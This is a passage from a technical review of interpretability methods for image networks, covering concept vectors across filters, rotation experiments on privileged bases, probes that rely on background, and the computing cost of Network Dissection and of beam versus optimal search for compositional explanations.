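Most of these groups have something visible in common. Filter 248 seems to respond to circular, swirling shapes, and washers and tunnels both have round openings. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such filters may respond to one coherent pattern that has no human label. The network may encode a single feature where Broden has several labels.

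Concept vectors show that concepts also share weaker filters. For segmentation in conv5, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.81, so they rely on much the same filters. When Fong and Vedaldi grouped the vectors into 50 clusters, "sky" was in the same cluster as "white", "blue" and "cloud". A layer can evidently use colour filters to help find the sky, so it may have information about sky even without a good sky filter.

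### Rotating the filters

Even if concepts are spread over many filters, the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that single filters are meaningful. Random mixtures of AlexNet's 256 conv5 filters detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original filters did. Szegedy and colleagues had argued in 2013 that single filters were no easier to interpret than random combinations, but they used a less strict test, judging each by the images that activated it most.

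Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations at each location by a random rotation matrix Q, which the next layer can undo by multiplying by the transpose of Q. They also tried partial rotations and found fewer concepts as the rotation grew.

To check that a network can learn from the mixtures, Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's top layers, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on places and on ImageNet, and interpretability dropped in both. For most concepts, the best single filter beat the best random mixture. Some mixtures, such as one for heads, had very consistent top images but a lower IoU, which may be why looking only at top images had suggested no difference between filters and mixtures.

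Single filters are probably special because of ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that in a network without such a step, one layer can rotate its outputs by any amount and the next can reverse the rotation, so a given unit could represent anything. ReLU removes this freedom because mixing outputs before it gives a different result from mixing them after it. For example, if two filters produce 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the network first replaced them with their sum and difference, 2 and 4, ReLU would change nothing and the next layer could still recover the −1.

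Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that the only invertible linear changes that can pass through ReLU in this way are reordering the filters and multiplying each by a positive number. They also repeated the rotation experiment on networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50. It made no difference in a version without ReLU at the output they examined, and it increased the number in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks an activation function there. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units than the standard ResNet-50. The result for AlexNet therefore doesn't extend to every layer of every network.

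*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. This is another kind of evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary.

None of this contradicts Net2Vec, which learns its combinations rather than mixing filters at random. A random mixture of 256 filters gives each one a weight of roughly 1/16 in magnitude. Its cosine similarity is typically about 0.06, both with any particular filter and with a concept vector that uses eight filters. Even the closest of 256 random mixtures would usually reach only about 0.2. Rotation would therefore wipe out detectors whether a concept depended on one filter or on eight. The experiment rules out the idea that any direction is as good as another, but it doesn't compare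 single filters with well-chosen combinations.

For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared every filter's own IoU with its learned weight in the combination, counting negative weights as zero. The correlation was significant at the 1% level for 47% of concepts in conv1, 69% in conv2 and 79% to 82% in the three deeper layers. Filters that detect a concept on their own thus tend to get larger weights. The correlation can still be weak, since with 256 filters a value of about 0.16 is significant at that level. But the result is consistent with single filters encoding recognisable pieces of a concept, and several of them together producing a better map.

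A layer like this has what *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages features to line up with single units, though the paper stresses that this doesn't guarantee they will.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared single filters with directions found from the network's activations, a comparison missing from the rotation experiment. They took 256 filters from an early part of a ResNet50 trained on small images and averaged each activation map to one number. They then used k-means clustering to group images with similar activations, and treated the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by using a separate network to measure how alike its five most strongly activating images looked. These directions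 scored higher than both single filters and directions from a sparse autoencoder. In a second test, a program had to choose which of two new images strongly activated a direction, by comparing both with the nine images that activated it most. It chose correctly more often for the directions than for single filters, even when Klindt and colleagues made the task harder by picking images with less extreme activations. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour, and smaller when it compared them by object category.

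The method found better directions even within the half of the filters that were easiest to interpret, so combining filters helped with more than just the confusing ones. But neither test compares a direction with labelled regions, so a direction could do well on both and still cover only a small part of a concept.

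## General categories with varied members

A concept vector applies the same weights to every picture. That seems reasonable for sky, which looks similar in most pictures, but "animal" covers herons and beetles, which look almost nothing alike. If the best single filter for "animal" has a low IoU, the layer may lack information about animals in general, or it may hold that information in separate filters for different animals.

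### When one weighted sum is enough

A weighted sum of filters can work for a general category even when its members vary. Suppose a layer has one filter for birds, one for dogs and one for beetles, and each outputs 1 on its own animal and 0 elsewhere. If these are the only animals in the dataset and they cover equal areas, each filter has an IoU of 1/3 for "animal". Adding the three filters gives 1 on every animal and 0 elsewhere, so the sum has an IoU of 1.

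A weighted sum can fail when the members of a category lie on opposite sides of things that don't belong to it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. A researcher then looks for a vector for "stripes". Here are made-up activations of two filters for which no such vector exists:

| Animal | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Striped |
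|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Lion | 1 | 0 | no |
| Cow | 0 | 1 | no |

The four animals sit at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can recognise each species. But whatever the weights, the scores of the tiger and the zebra add up to the same total as those of the lion and the cow. If both striped animals score above a threshold, at least one of the plain ones must too.

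Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the vector with a region that can have a curved boundary. They compare an image's activations h with those of example images:

ρ(h) = average closeness of h to examples with the concept − average closeness of h to examples without it

The image lies in the concept's region if ρ is positive. In practice, a support vector classifier draws a similar boundary from fewer stored examples. Such regions reportedly describe how concepts are scattered through a layer more accurately than vectors do.

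The example shows that a single vector can fail, but not how often it does. With three filters, the four animals would usually not lie in one plane, and a flat boundary could then separate any of them from the rest. With n filters, the same holds for n + 1 points, as long as they don't all lie in one hyperplane. Deep layers have hundreds of filters, so a flat boundary could usually separate any one of hundreds of points from the rest. But pictures of tigers form a cloud of points rather than a single point, so only experiments can settle whether one vector is enough.

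### Classifiers for "mammal", "animal" and "whole"

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) tested this on networks trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 fairly specific classes. WordNet groups those classes under general terms such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". The term "whole", near the top, includes animals, people and plants. The networks never saw these general labels in training.

The method locates concepts without human outlines. For each picture, Wang and colleagues calculated how strongly the score for its class depended on the activations at each position in a layer. They scaled these values from 0 to 1 and kept the positions at 0.5 or above. For "mammal", they pooled the positions kept for every kind of mammal, then trained a linear classifier with one weight per filter to separate them from positions kept for other concepts and from the background.

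In an early layer of VGG-19 the mammal classifier was useless, with an F1 score of 0.04. In a late layer it reached about 0.8. Its maps improved with depth as well:

| Layer of VGG-19 (PyTorch number) | Share of the target region covered | Rank correlation with the target map |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7% | 0.05 |
| 7 | 13.0% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 28.7% | 0.31 |
| 14 | 35.1% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 58.4% | 0.45 |
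| 25 | 67.8% | 0.52 |
| 30 | 76.4% | 0.60 |

These figures measure how well the classifier matches the network's own map of influential positions, not how well it outlines a mammal as a person would. They suggest that different mammals share something in the late layers that a single vector can pick out. The classifier covered little of the target region in pictures of other things, only 8.8% for people (whom WordNet lists separately from mammals) and 3.6% for plants.

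The more general "whole" classifier covered 88% of the target region on average, but coverage varied widely among the category's members, from 87% for birds, 82% for carnivores and 69% for reptiles to 60% for plants, 57% for aquatic mammals and 34% for people. The mix of training pictures is one likely reason. Wang and colleagues note that ImageNet has few plant classes, and it has even fewer classes of people. A vector fitted to a general category will tend to suit its most common members, which a single average score doesn't show.

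Individual filters seem to hold some of the information. Filter 445 in the late VGG-19 layer contributed most to the classifiers for animals, vertebrates, mammals and carnivores, and also contributed to the one for canines. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result for directions, in which the direction for "mammal" builds on the one for "animal". A high contribution doesn't always mean a filter is active on the concept, because HINT counts both increases and decreases. Filter 199 ranks high for both birds and cars, but Wang and colleagues found it active on birds' heads and inactive on car wheels.

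### Localisation with more filters

Wang and colleagues also checked their classifiers against human-drawn boxes. They tested an "animal" classifier on the bird images in CUB and a "whole" classifier on ImageNet, using the same IoU cut-off as in the BAS tests, 0.5. They ranked the filters in a layer by contribution and trained classifiers on the top 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

| Filters used | VGG-16, CUB | ResNet50, CUB | Inception v3, CUB | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet50, ImageNet | Inception v3, ImageNet |
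|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 49.0% | 64.7% | 59.7% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 54.1% |
| 40% | 61.3% | 77.3% | 52.8% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| 80% | 64.8% | 80.2% | 56.2% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 58.7% |

Adding filters clearly helped in ResNet50, helped less steadily in Inception v3, and didn't help in VGG-16, where the top 10% did about as well as any larger set. Wang and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 relies more on combinations of filters. When they picked ResNet50's filters at random, the result for CUB rose from 4.7% with a tenth of the filters to 76.5% with four fifths, because a small random set misses needed filters that a large one mostly includes.

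Many of these figures are higher than those HINT lists for methods designed to locate objects, but the comparison is probably biased in HINT's favor. HINT lists plain CAM at 42.7% for ResNet50 on CUB, while the BAS paper lists it at 57.4%. The lower figure seems to count only images with both the right species and a good box, while HINT's own results count any image with a good box.

The general classifiers also tended to mark more of each object than the narrow ones did. A "bird" classifier mainly marked distinctive details such as eyes and heads, while "whole" marked most of the body. Wang and colleagues explain that the training regions for "whole" include the features of all its subcategories. Although broad concepts score low, they can therefore suffer less from partial coverage than specific ones.

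Neither box test is a hard test of variety. CUB contains only birds, so a classifier that had learned nothing about other animals could do well on it. "Whole" covers so much that the classifier mainly has to separate objects from background. Training an "animal" vector without any birds and then measuring how well it finds birds would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

### One vector per image

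A single vector that can locate most members of a category may still hide differences between them. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade look for these differences in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* by fitting a separate vector to each image. They had found that a vector fitted to as few as 50 to 100 images already averages out the smaller subcategories.

The method fits weights as Net2Vec does, but without the activation threshold. For one picture of a car, it starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them over 50 rounds so that the weighted sum of the filters is positive on the car and negative elsewhere. It compares this weighted map with the car's mask on a 100-by-100 grid. The final weights form one vector for that car in that picture.

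Next, the method clusters the vectors by treating each one as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. This produces a tree. Cutting the tree at some height gives a set of clusters, and the average vector of each can serve as a concept vector for one sub-kind.

Mikriukov and colleagues used images from three datasets. They took 2,382 images from MS COCO, with 3,212 concept masks for 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals, and 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC, with 2,147 masks for 20 concepts. The third dataset has 165 images of capybaras, which the networks had not seen in training.

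They tested six networks. The table's IoU column gives the range of average scores across the layers they tried, measured on 950 masks from MS COCO. Purity is the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster, measured at the best of two or three layers.

| Network | Type and task | IoU on the picture used for fitting | Purity, MS COCO | Purity, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
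| MobileNetV3 | convolutional classifier | 0.63–0.69 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | convolutional classifier | 0.55–0.67 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| YOLOv5 | convolutional detector | 0.55–0.70 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| ViT | transformer classifier | 0.55–0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| SWIN | transformer classifier | 0.02–0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DETR | transformer detector | 0.66–0.77 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

SWIN's lowest score comes from its first layer, where 97% of the fits failed. The other scores are much higher than anything Network Dissection reports, but each vector only separates one object from one background, in the same picture it was fitted on.

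In the two detectors, the car vectors formed clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only near and middle-distance clusters, perhaps because ImageNet pictures mostly show objects close up and because deep classifier maps are coarse. The person vectors formed clusters by distance, pose and activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing. The researchers chose by hand where to cut the clustering tree, so the number of clusters depends partly on their judgment.

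Truck vectors turned up in the clusters for cars and buses, partly because the label "truck" covers vehicles as different as vans, pickups and semi-trailers. Some of the overlap came from labelling errors, where annotators had marked the same vehicle as both a car and a truck.

The most general categories looked more orderly. Animals and vehicles occupied separate areas, and most of the mixing was within each area. The capybaras appeared among the other animals, and the method sometimes confused them with bears. These networks therefore seem to represent "animal" in some way, even where individual species overlap.

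### Do sub-kinds lower the score?

The segmentation tests on MS COCO give some idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a single vector for a concept. The cluster averages did about as well as full Net2Vec, or slightly better. The average of all a concept's vectors did worse, about as well as Net2Vec with 16 filters. Network Dissection's single filter did worst.

Mikriukov and colleagues take their results as evidence that a single vector is too simple to describe a concept. That seems right if the aim is to describe how a network's representations of cars differ, but a single vector seems to lose little when the aim is to locate cars. The comparison used the best-matching cluster average, which favors the clusters, and they still barely beat a single Net2Vec vector. Vectors trained directly on each sub-kind might do better than averages, so the test doesn't rule out a larger gain from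 using several vectors.

Network Dissection's last-place result should also be interpreted cautiously. To treat all methods alike, the researchers dropped its usual 0.5% cap and counted a filter as active wherever its value was positive. The cap therefore can't explain the poor result, but the looser threshold may have let in many weak activations.

The clusters for near and distant cars seem to conflict with Schwalbe's earlier experiment, in which vectors for near and distant legs were fairly similar. Background could explain part of the difference. Schwalbe fitted each vector to thousands of people in many settings, whereas a vector for one picture only has to separate a car from its surroundings. A distant car usually has more road and buildings around it, so the two vectors can differ even if the network represents both cars the same way.

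Mikriukov and colleagues warn that the vectors describe a concept against its background. When they searched for the vectors closest to that of a cat beside a monitor, they mostly found other cats beside monitors. A cluster of surfers may therefore be partly a cluster of people in front of the sea. The researchers consider this useful for finding unusual pictures, but it makes the clusters less reliable as evidence of sub-kinds. Separating the effect of the object from that of the background would require pictures of the same objects on random backgrounds.

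### Accurate probes that rely on the wrong regions

Fitting a vector to many images doesn't remove the influence of background either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied linear probes that detect only whether an image contains a concept. For 148 Broden objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image, they trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The probes used activations from a late block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

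That block produces about 100,000 values per image, so a probe with one weight per value has far more weights than training pictures. All 148 probes classified their training pictures perfectly, but this is weak evidence about the network, because a probe with that many weights could fit almost any division of 100 pictures.

On new pictures the probes averaged 81% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. To find out what this accuracy depended on, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected 50 pictures without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly accepted. They trained a second probe with those mistakes as its positive examples, so it never saw a horse labelled "horse", and then tested it on pictures of real horses. They did the same for every concept. The second probes averaged 74%, and their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the original probes, compared with 0.44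 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting.

The researchers attribute a significant part of the original accuracy to features that often accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it, such as roads and buildings for cars. The vector for "sky" had a similarity of −0.37 with the vector for "toilet" and −0.36 with the vector for "countertop", which suggests it partly separates outdoor pictures from indoor ones.

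Not all of these features are background. The dog probe's mistakes appeared to involve features of living animals, which would be right for "animal" but are misleading for "dog". A probe can therefore fail at its own concept because it has learned a more general one. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a probe may use shortcuts that separate its training examples and miss the more general structure.

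To see where a probe's evidence comes from, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split its score by position:

evidence at a position = sum over filters of (weight × activation) + constant / number of positions

The values add up to the probe's total score. For cars, much of the evidence came from the wheels and the road beneath them. For buildings, it often came from an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Using the same weights at every position greatly reduced the corner's contribution.

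### Measuring alignment

The paper proposes three kinds of measure to replace plain accuracy. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that lack the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence that falls inside the concept mask. Robustness measures how little the score changes when the picture changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a horizontal flip, added noise, loss of colour or a new background.

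The table gives results for probes with the same weights at every position.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Trained to predict the concept mask | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Average of classifier and mask vectors | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |
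| Trained on both tasks at once | 82.1% | 54.7% | 0.152 |

Training on masks gave the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest hard accuracy, as one would expect if the other probes relied more on background. Even so, that hard accuracy, 60.7%, is not far above chance. Some of the drop may occur because the pasted pictures look unlike anything in the training set.

The robustness scores are all above 0.9, but that is less impressive than it sounds. The measure is

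R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

where v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in activations. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any change and would score about 0.997. The probes scored between 0.908 and 0.993 when the background changed. A high score is therefore useful only for a probe that also detects its concept.

Like an uncorrected IoU, the segmentation score favours large objects, because evidence spread evenly over the image gets a score equal to the fraction of the image that the object fills. Comparing concepts would require subtracting this baseline, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report only averages over the 148 concepts.

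The paper doesn't break down its results by size or generality, so it can't show whether probes for broad concepts are worse aligned. Its best evidence on a varied category concerns dogs, since 117 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. Moving a picture's activations in the direction of the dog vector raised the score of a dog class about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. One vector evidently affects many breeds in a similar way, although several late layers didn't show the effect.

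Dogs are still much more alike than animals or machines are. Researchers can't use Broden to test much broader categories, because its makers left out words they judged too general.

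## The computing cost of matching every unit to every concept

Adding the general words that Broden lacks would create more labels to score, and scoring is already slow in large networks. Part of the slowness comes from how researchers store and count activations, and better programming can remove most of that part. Explaining units with combinations of concepts is harder to speed up, because each concept added to a formula multiplies the number of possible formulas by thousands.

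### Storing activations and scoring pairs

A layer with K filters and maps of H by W positions produces K × H × W values per image. Storing them for N images takes

N × K × H × W × b bytes

where b is the size of one number, or 4 bytes in the common 32-bit format. The table applies this formula to Broden's 63,305 images.

| Layer | Values per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 256 filters, 13 by 13 maps (AlexNet's conv5) | 43,264 | 11 GB |
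| 2,048 filters, 7 by 7 maps | 100,352 | 25 GB |
| 256 filters, 56 by 56 maps | 802,816 | 203 GB |

Early layers tend to need the most storage, even though later layers usually have more filters. Networks often double the number of filters when they halve the width and height of the maps, which halves the total number of values.

Adding concepts increases the scoring work but not the storage. Pairing each of a layer's 2,048 filters with each of 1,197 concepts gives 2.45 million pairs, and each pair needs an IoU over the whole dataset. At 224 by 224 pixels per image, Broden has about 3.2 billion pixels, so checking every pixel for every pair would take nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ comparisons for one layer.

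Most of those comparisons are unnecessary. If a filter marks an area A, a concept covers an area B, and they share an area I, then

IoU = I / (A + B − I)

Only I has to be counted separately for each pair of filter and concept. A program can count B once per concept, and A once per filter for each category of labels. To find I, it can go through the images one at a time, look only at the pixels where a filter is active, and add one to a running count for each label it finds there. If 0.5% of pixels are active and each has about three labels, this takes about 10¹¹ steps, roughly 80,000 times fewer than checking every pair at every pixel. The 2.45 million running counts fit in about 20 MB.

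The speedup depends on the tight activation threshold. La Rosa and colleagues point out that wide activation ranges slow the calculation because the program can skip fewer zeros. If a filter is active on a third of all pixels, the same count takes about 67 times as many steps as it does with the tight threshold.

Methods that don't locate concepts can be faster still. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, reduce each activation map to its average and compare these averages with scores from a model that matches images to text. They labelled every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. The method in *LINE* (2026) is much slower. It uses a language model and generates new images for each unit. It took about 500 seconds per unit, or 78 hours for 564 units of a ResNet18, and most of that time was spent generating the images. At the same speed, 2,048 units would take about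 12 days. However, the time grows only in proportion to the number of units, and researchers can divide the units among several machines.

### Net2Vec on a large detector

Schwalbe ran into these limits when applying Net2Vec to Mask R-CNN, the object detector in the experiment on near and distant people. Net2Vec uses Network Dissection's activation threshold, and its procedure for finding the exact threshold loads the whole dataset's activations into memory at once, which Schwalbe considered infeasible for large models and datasets. Net2Vec also weights errors by the concept's average size, and calculating the weights takes a computationally heavy pass over the data before training.

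Schwalbe solved the memory problem by dropping the threshold, which had no effect on test performance. The paper gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't name the network, so it is unclear whether the result covers Mask R-CNN.

There were two ways to avoid the first pass for the weights. One was to calculate the weights separately for each small batch of images during training. The other was to use the Dice loss, which needs no weights:

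Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ M·P / (Σ M + Σ P)

Here M is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere, P is the predicted value between 0 and 1, and the sums run over the pixels of one image. Background pixels correctly predicted as 0 add nothing to any of the sums, so they can't dominate the loss when the concept is small. For a concept that fills 5% of the image, the loss is 0 for a perfect map, 0.90 for a map that marks every pixel, and 1 for a map that marks none.

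Schwalbe also cached the activations of most layers in a 16-bit format, which takes half the space of 32-bit numbers and changes each value by at most about 0.4%. Caching saves time because training uses the same activations repeatedly. Schwalbe trained each concept vector five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and each run took up to five rounds. Without a cache, the network might have had to process each image 20 times to train the vectors for one concept.

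Three of Mask R-CNN's layers were too large even for this. A hypothetical layer with 256 filters and 100 by 100 maps would need 51 GB to store its maps for 10,000 images as 16-bit numbers.

According to Mikriukov and colleagues, the memory that methods of this kind need generally grows in proportion to the number of images, the number of filters and the area of the maps. Training time grows with the same three factors and with the number of training rounds. Fitting one vector per image, as they do, takes about as much computation as fitting a single vector to all the images. Clustering the vectors afterwards takes more, because its time and memory grow with the square of the number of images.

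### Finding a threshold without storing every value

Net2Vec can work without a threshold because training finds weights that separate the concept from everything else. Network Dissection needs a threshold to turn a single filter's activations into a concept map, but it can find that threshold without holding all the activations in memory.

The threshold depends only on the top 0.5% of a filter's values, so a program can go through the images one at a time and keep a list of the largest values so far for each filter. When it finishes, the smallest value on each list is the exact threshold. With 7 by 7 maps, a filter produces about 3.1 million values over Broden, and its list holds about 15,510 of them. The lists for 2,048 filters take up 127 MB, compared with 25 GB for all the activations. For 256 filters with 56 by 56 maps, the lists take up 1 GB instead of 203 GB.

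Computing each filter's threshold exactly requires a list of values that grows with the dataset. A streaming quantile estimate avoids this growth but introduces a small error. The simplest version keeps a random sample of m values per filter. It stores the first m values, and from then on the i-th value replaces a random stored one with probability m/i. This gives every value so far the same chance of being in the sample. The estimated threshold is the level that 0.5% of the final sample exceeds.

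The fraction of all activations above this estimate has a standard error of about

√(0.005 × 0.995 / m)

With 100,000 values per filter, the typical sampling error is 0.022 percentage points, so a filter would typically be active on between 0.48% and 0.52% of locations. For a concept that covers a fifth of the pixels, the highest possible IoU would then be between 0.024 and 0.026 instead of exactly 0.025, a difference that hardly matters. Quantile sketches, a more elaborate method, keep a short summary of the values with their approximate ranks, and some guarantee a maximum error.

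Both approaches need two passes through the images, one to find the threshold and one to apply it. Network Dissection enlarges the activation map before applying the threshold, so it needs the original activation values, not just a record of which grid positions exceeded the threshold. The program therefore has to run the network twice or keep the activations on disk. Either option avoids the memory problem but takes a moderate amount of extra time or disk space.

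### Why formulas are harder

The computation for compositional explanations, which join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, can't be reduced in the same way. Makinwa and colleagues used 1,093 concepts, after removing those with fewer than five samples. There are about 1.3 billion ways to pick three of them in order (1,093 × 1,092 × 1,091). The two operators joining the three concepts can each be OR, AND or AND NOT, which gives nine combinations for each ordered pick and about 11.7 billion formulas in total.

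Some of these are duplicates, since "A OR B OR C" means the same in any order. But order often matters, because operators apply from left to right. For example, "(table OR sink) AND white" covers white tables and white sinks, while "(white AND table) OR sink" covers white tables and sinks of any colour.

Adding a fourth concept to three-term formulas would multiply the number of possible formulas by about 3,300. Even a computer a thousand times faster couldn't search all the four-term formulas in the time now needed for three-term ones. Mu and Andreas settled on ten terms for images because longer formulas added little, and there are about 5 × 10³⁴ ten-term formulas. Doubling the number of concepts in the vocabulary has a smaller effect, multiplying the number of three-term formulas by eight.

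Beam search scores only a tiny fraction of the possible formulas, because it keeps the b best at each step and extends only those. La Rosa and colleagues estimate that finding a formula of n terms takes at least (n − 1) × b times as long as Network Dissection. With three terms and a beam of five, that is at least ten times as long, or fifty times if five activation ranges are explained instead of one.

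They reduced this cost with a quick estimate of each formula's IoU. For every image, the estimate uses the areas of the concepts, their overlap with the filter's active region, and rectangles drawn inside and around each concept. From these it calculates the largest possible intersection and the smallest possible area for the formula, which together give an upper limit on the IoU. The search calculates the exact IoU only for formulas whose limit could place them among the best found so far. It finds the same formula as ordinary beam search, so it also misses any better formula that beam search misses.

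### What beam search can miss

Beam search fails when a good formula consists of concepts that score badly on their own. Suppose a filter marks every white table and nothing else, and is active on 0.5% of the pixels. If tables cover 10% of the pixels and white covers 20%, "table" scores 0.05 and "white" scores 0.025, while "white AND table" would score 1. But if five other concepts, such as plates and glasses, each score 0.06, a beam of five drops both "table" and "white" in the first round. The search then never tries "white AND table" by itself.

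Widespread concepts are especially likely to drop out this way because the activation threshold caps their individual scores. The search can still add them to a formula later, but it can no longer start one from them.

In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. The search covers formulas up to a set length that don't repeat a concept and that apply OR, AND and AND NOT from left to right, so the guarantee excludes formulas such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".

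The search depends on limits that are quick to calculate. It first separates pixels with exactly one label from those with several. For pixels with one label, the effect of each operator is certain. For example, AND removes them all, because none can belong to two concepts. For pixels with several labels, the counts for each concept give only a range. If a filter is active on ten such pixels in an image, and concept A covers six of them and concept B seven, then the two concepts overlap on between three and six of those pixels.

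| Formula | Fewest active pixels it can cover | Most it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 7 | 10 |
| A AND B | 3 | 6 |
| A AND NOT B | 0 | 3 |

The method calculates similar ranges for pixels where the filter is inactive. Dividing the largest possible intersection by the smallest possible union gives an upper limit on the formula's IoU, and dividing the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union gives a lower limit. For unfinished formulas, the method also accounts for the most that further concepts could add.

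The search always continues with the formula that has the highest upper limit. It discards any formula whose upper limit is below another formula's lower limit, since the discarded formula can't be the best. To save time, it starts with rough limits based on totals for the whole dataset and calculates more precise limits image by image only for promising formulas. When no formulas remain, the best one found must be optimal.

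### Running times

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the methods on 50 units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognize places. They used formulas of up to three terms, a beam width of five and the usual 0.5% threshold. The times below are in seconds per unit on a single graphics card.

| Labels | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with the 2023 estimate | Beam search with the new limits |
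|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: 25 concepts, no overlap | 0.08 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 0.17 |
| ADE20K: 847 concepts, no overlap | 91 | 450 | 38 | 12 |
| Broden: 1,198 concepts, many overlaps | 5,768 | 5,929 | 102 | 123 |

On Broden, the optimal search calculated rough limits on the IoU of about 128 million formulas per unit, but the exact IoU of only 47 on average. Ordinary beam search took slightly longer and calculated the exact IoU of 53,775 formulas, about one in every 290,000 possible formulas. At beam search's rate of 0.11 seconds per formula, checking all 15.4 billion would take about 54 years for a single unit.

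La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that an exhaustive search would take much longer, about 400 million hours, assuming 0.005 seconds per formula. That figure seems too high because it matches 0.005 seconds for each of their 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, a count that includes the separate comparisons needed to score each formula. At 0.005 seconds per formula, 15.4 billion formulas would take about 21,000 hours, or more than two years, per unit.

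The optimal search is therefore a large improvement, but it is still slow for whole layers. At the speed measured on Broden, it would take 34 days on one graphics card to process ResNet18's 512 units, while beam search with the 2023 estimate would take less than 15 hours. The last layer examined in DenseNet161 would take the optimal search about 197 days, because it has 2,208 units and each took longer on average.

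The new limits also make beam search practical for longer formulas. With ADE20K's 847 concepts, lengthening formulas from three terms to twenty raised the search time from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes per unit. With the 2023 estimate, it rose from 0.62 to about 27 minutes.

### How often beam search falls short

On Broden, beam search often returned a different formula than the optimal search did. The second column includes cases where the two formulas had the same IoU. The third column leaves out those ties and is calculated from the published shares. The last two columns cover only units for which the formulas differed.

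| Network | Different formula | Lower IoU than the optimum | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains in IoU are small, so beam search is usually good enough for comparing networks by their average scores, but it is less reliable for describing individual units. Most of the differences involved both the concepts chosen and how the formula joined them, and many involved AND or AND NOT, as one would expect if beam search drops concepts that are useful only in combination.

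In one real example, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white" with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink" with 0.040. This tiny difference could decide whether a unit reaches the usual cut-off for a detector. The formulas also differ in meaning, since only the first implies that the colour of the sink matters.

Beam search can return a misleading formula even when it ties with the optimal search. For another unit, it returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no picture labelled as both, so there is no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes only flowers in dining rooms, and the dataset does contain those.

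La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison on 50 DenseNet161 units with a wider range of high activations. Beam search returned a different formula for 33% of the units, so the results don't depend entirely on the tight threshold.

The optimal search is slowest for units that match nothing well, because many formulas then have similar limits and the search can discard few of them. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the optimal search only for units that seem interpretable, which usually means an IoU of at least 0.04. This would save a lot of time, but it could exclude filters for widespread concepts, since the usual activation threshold can keep even a perfect filter for such a concept below 0.04. Such a filter would look uninterpretable and be skipped unless beam search found a narrower formula that fitted its strongest activations.

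## Labelled vocabularies and automatic labelling with language

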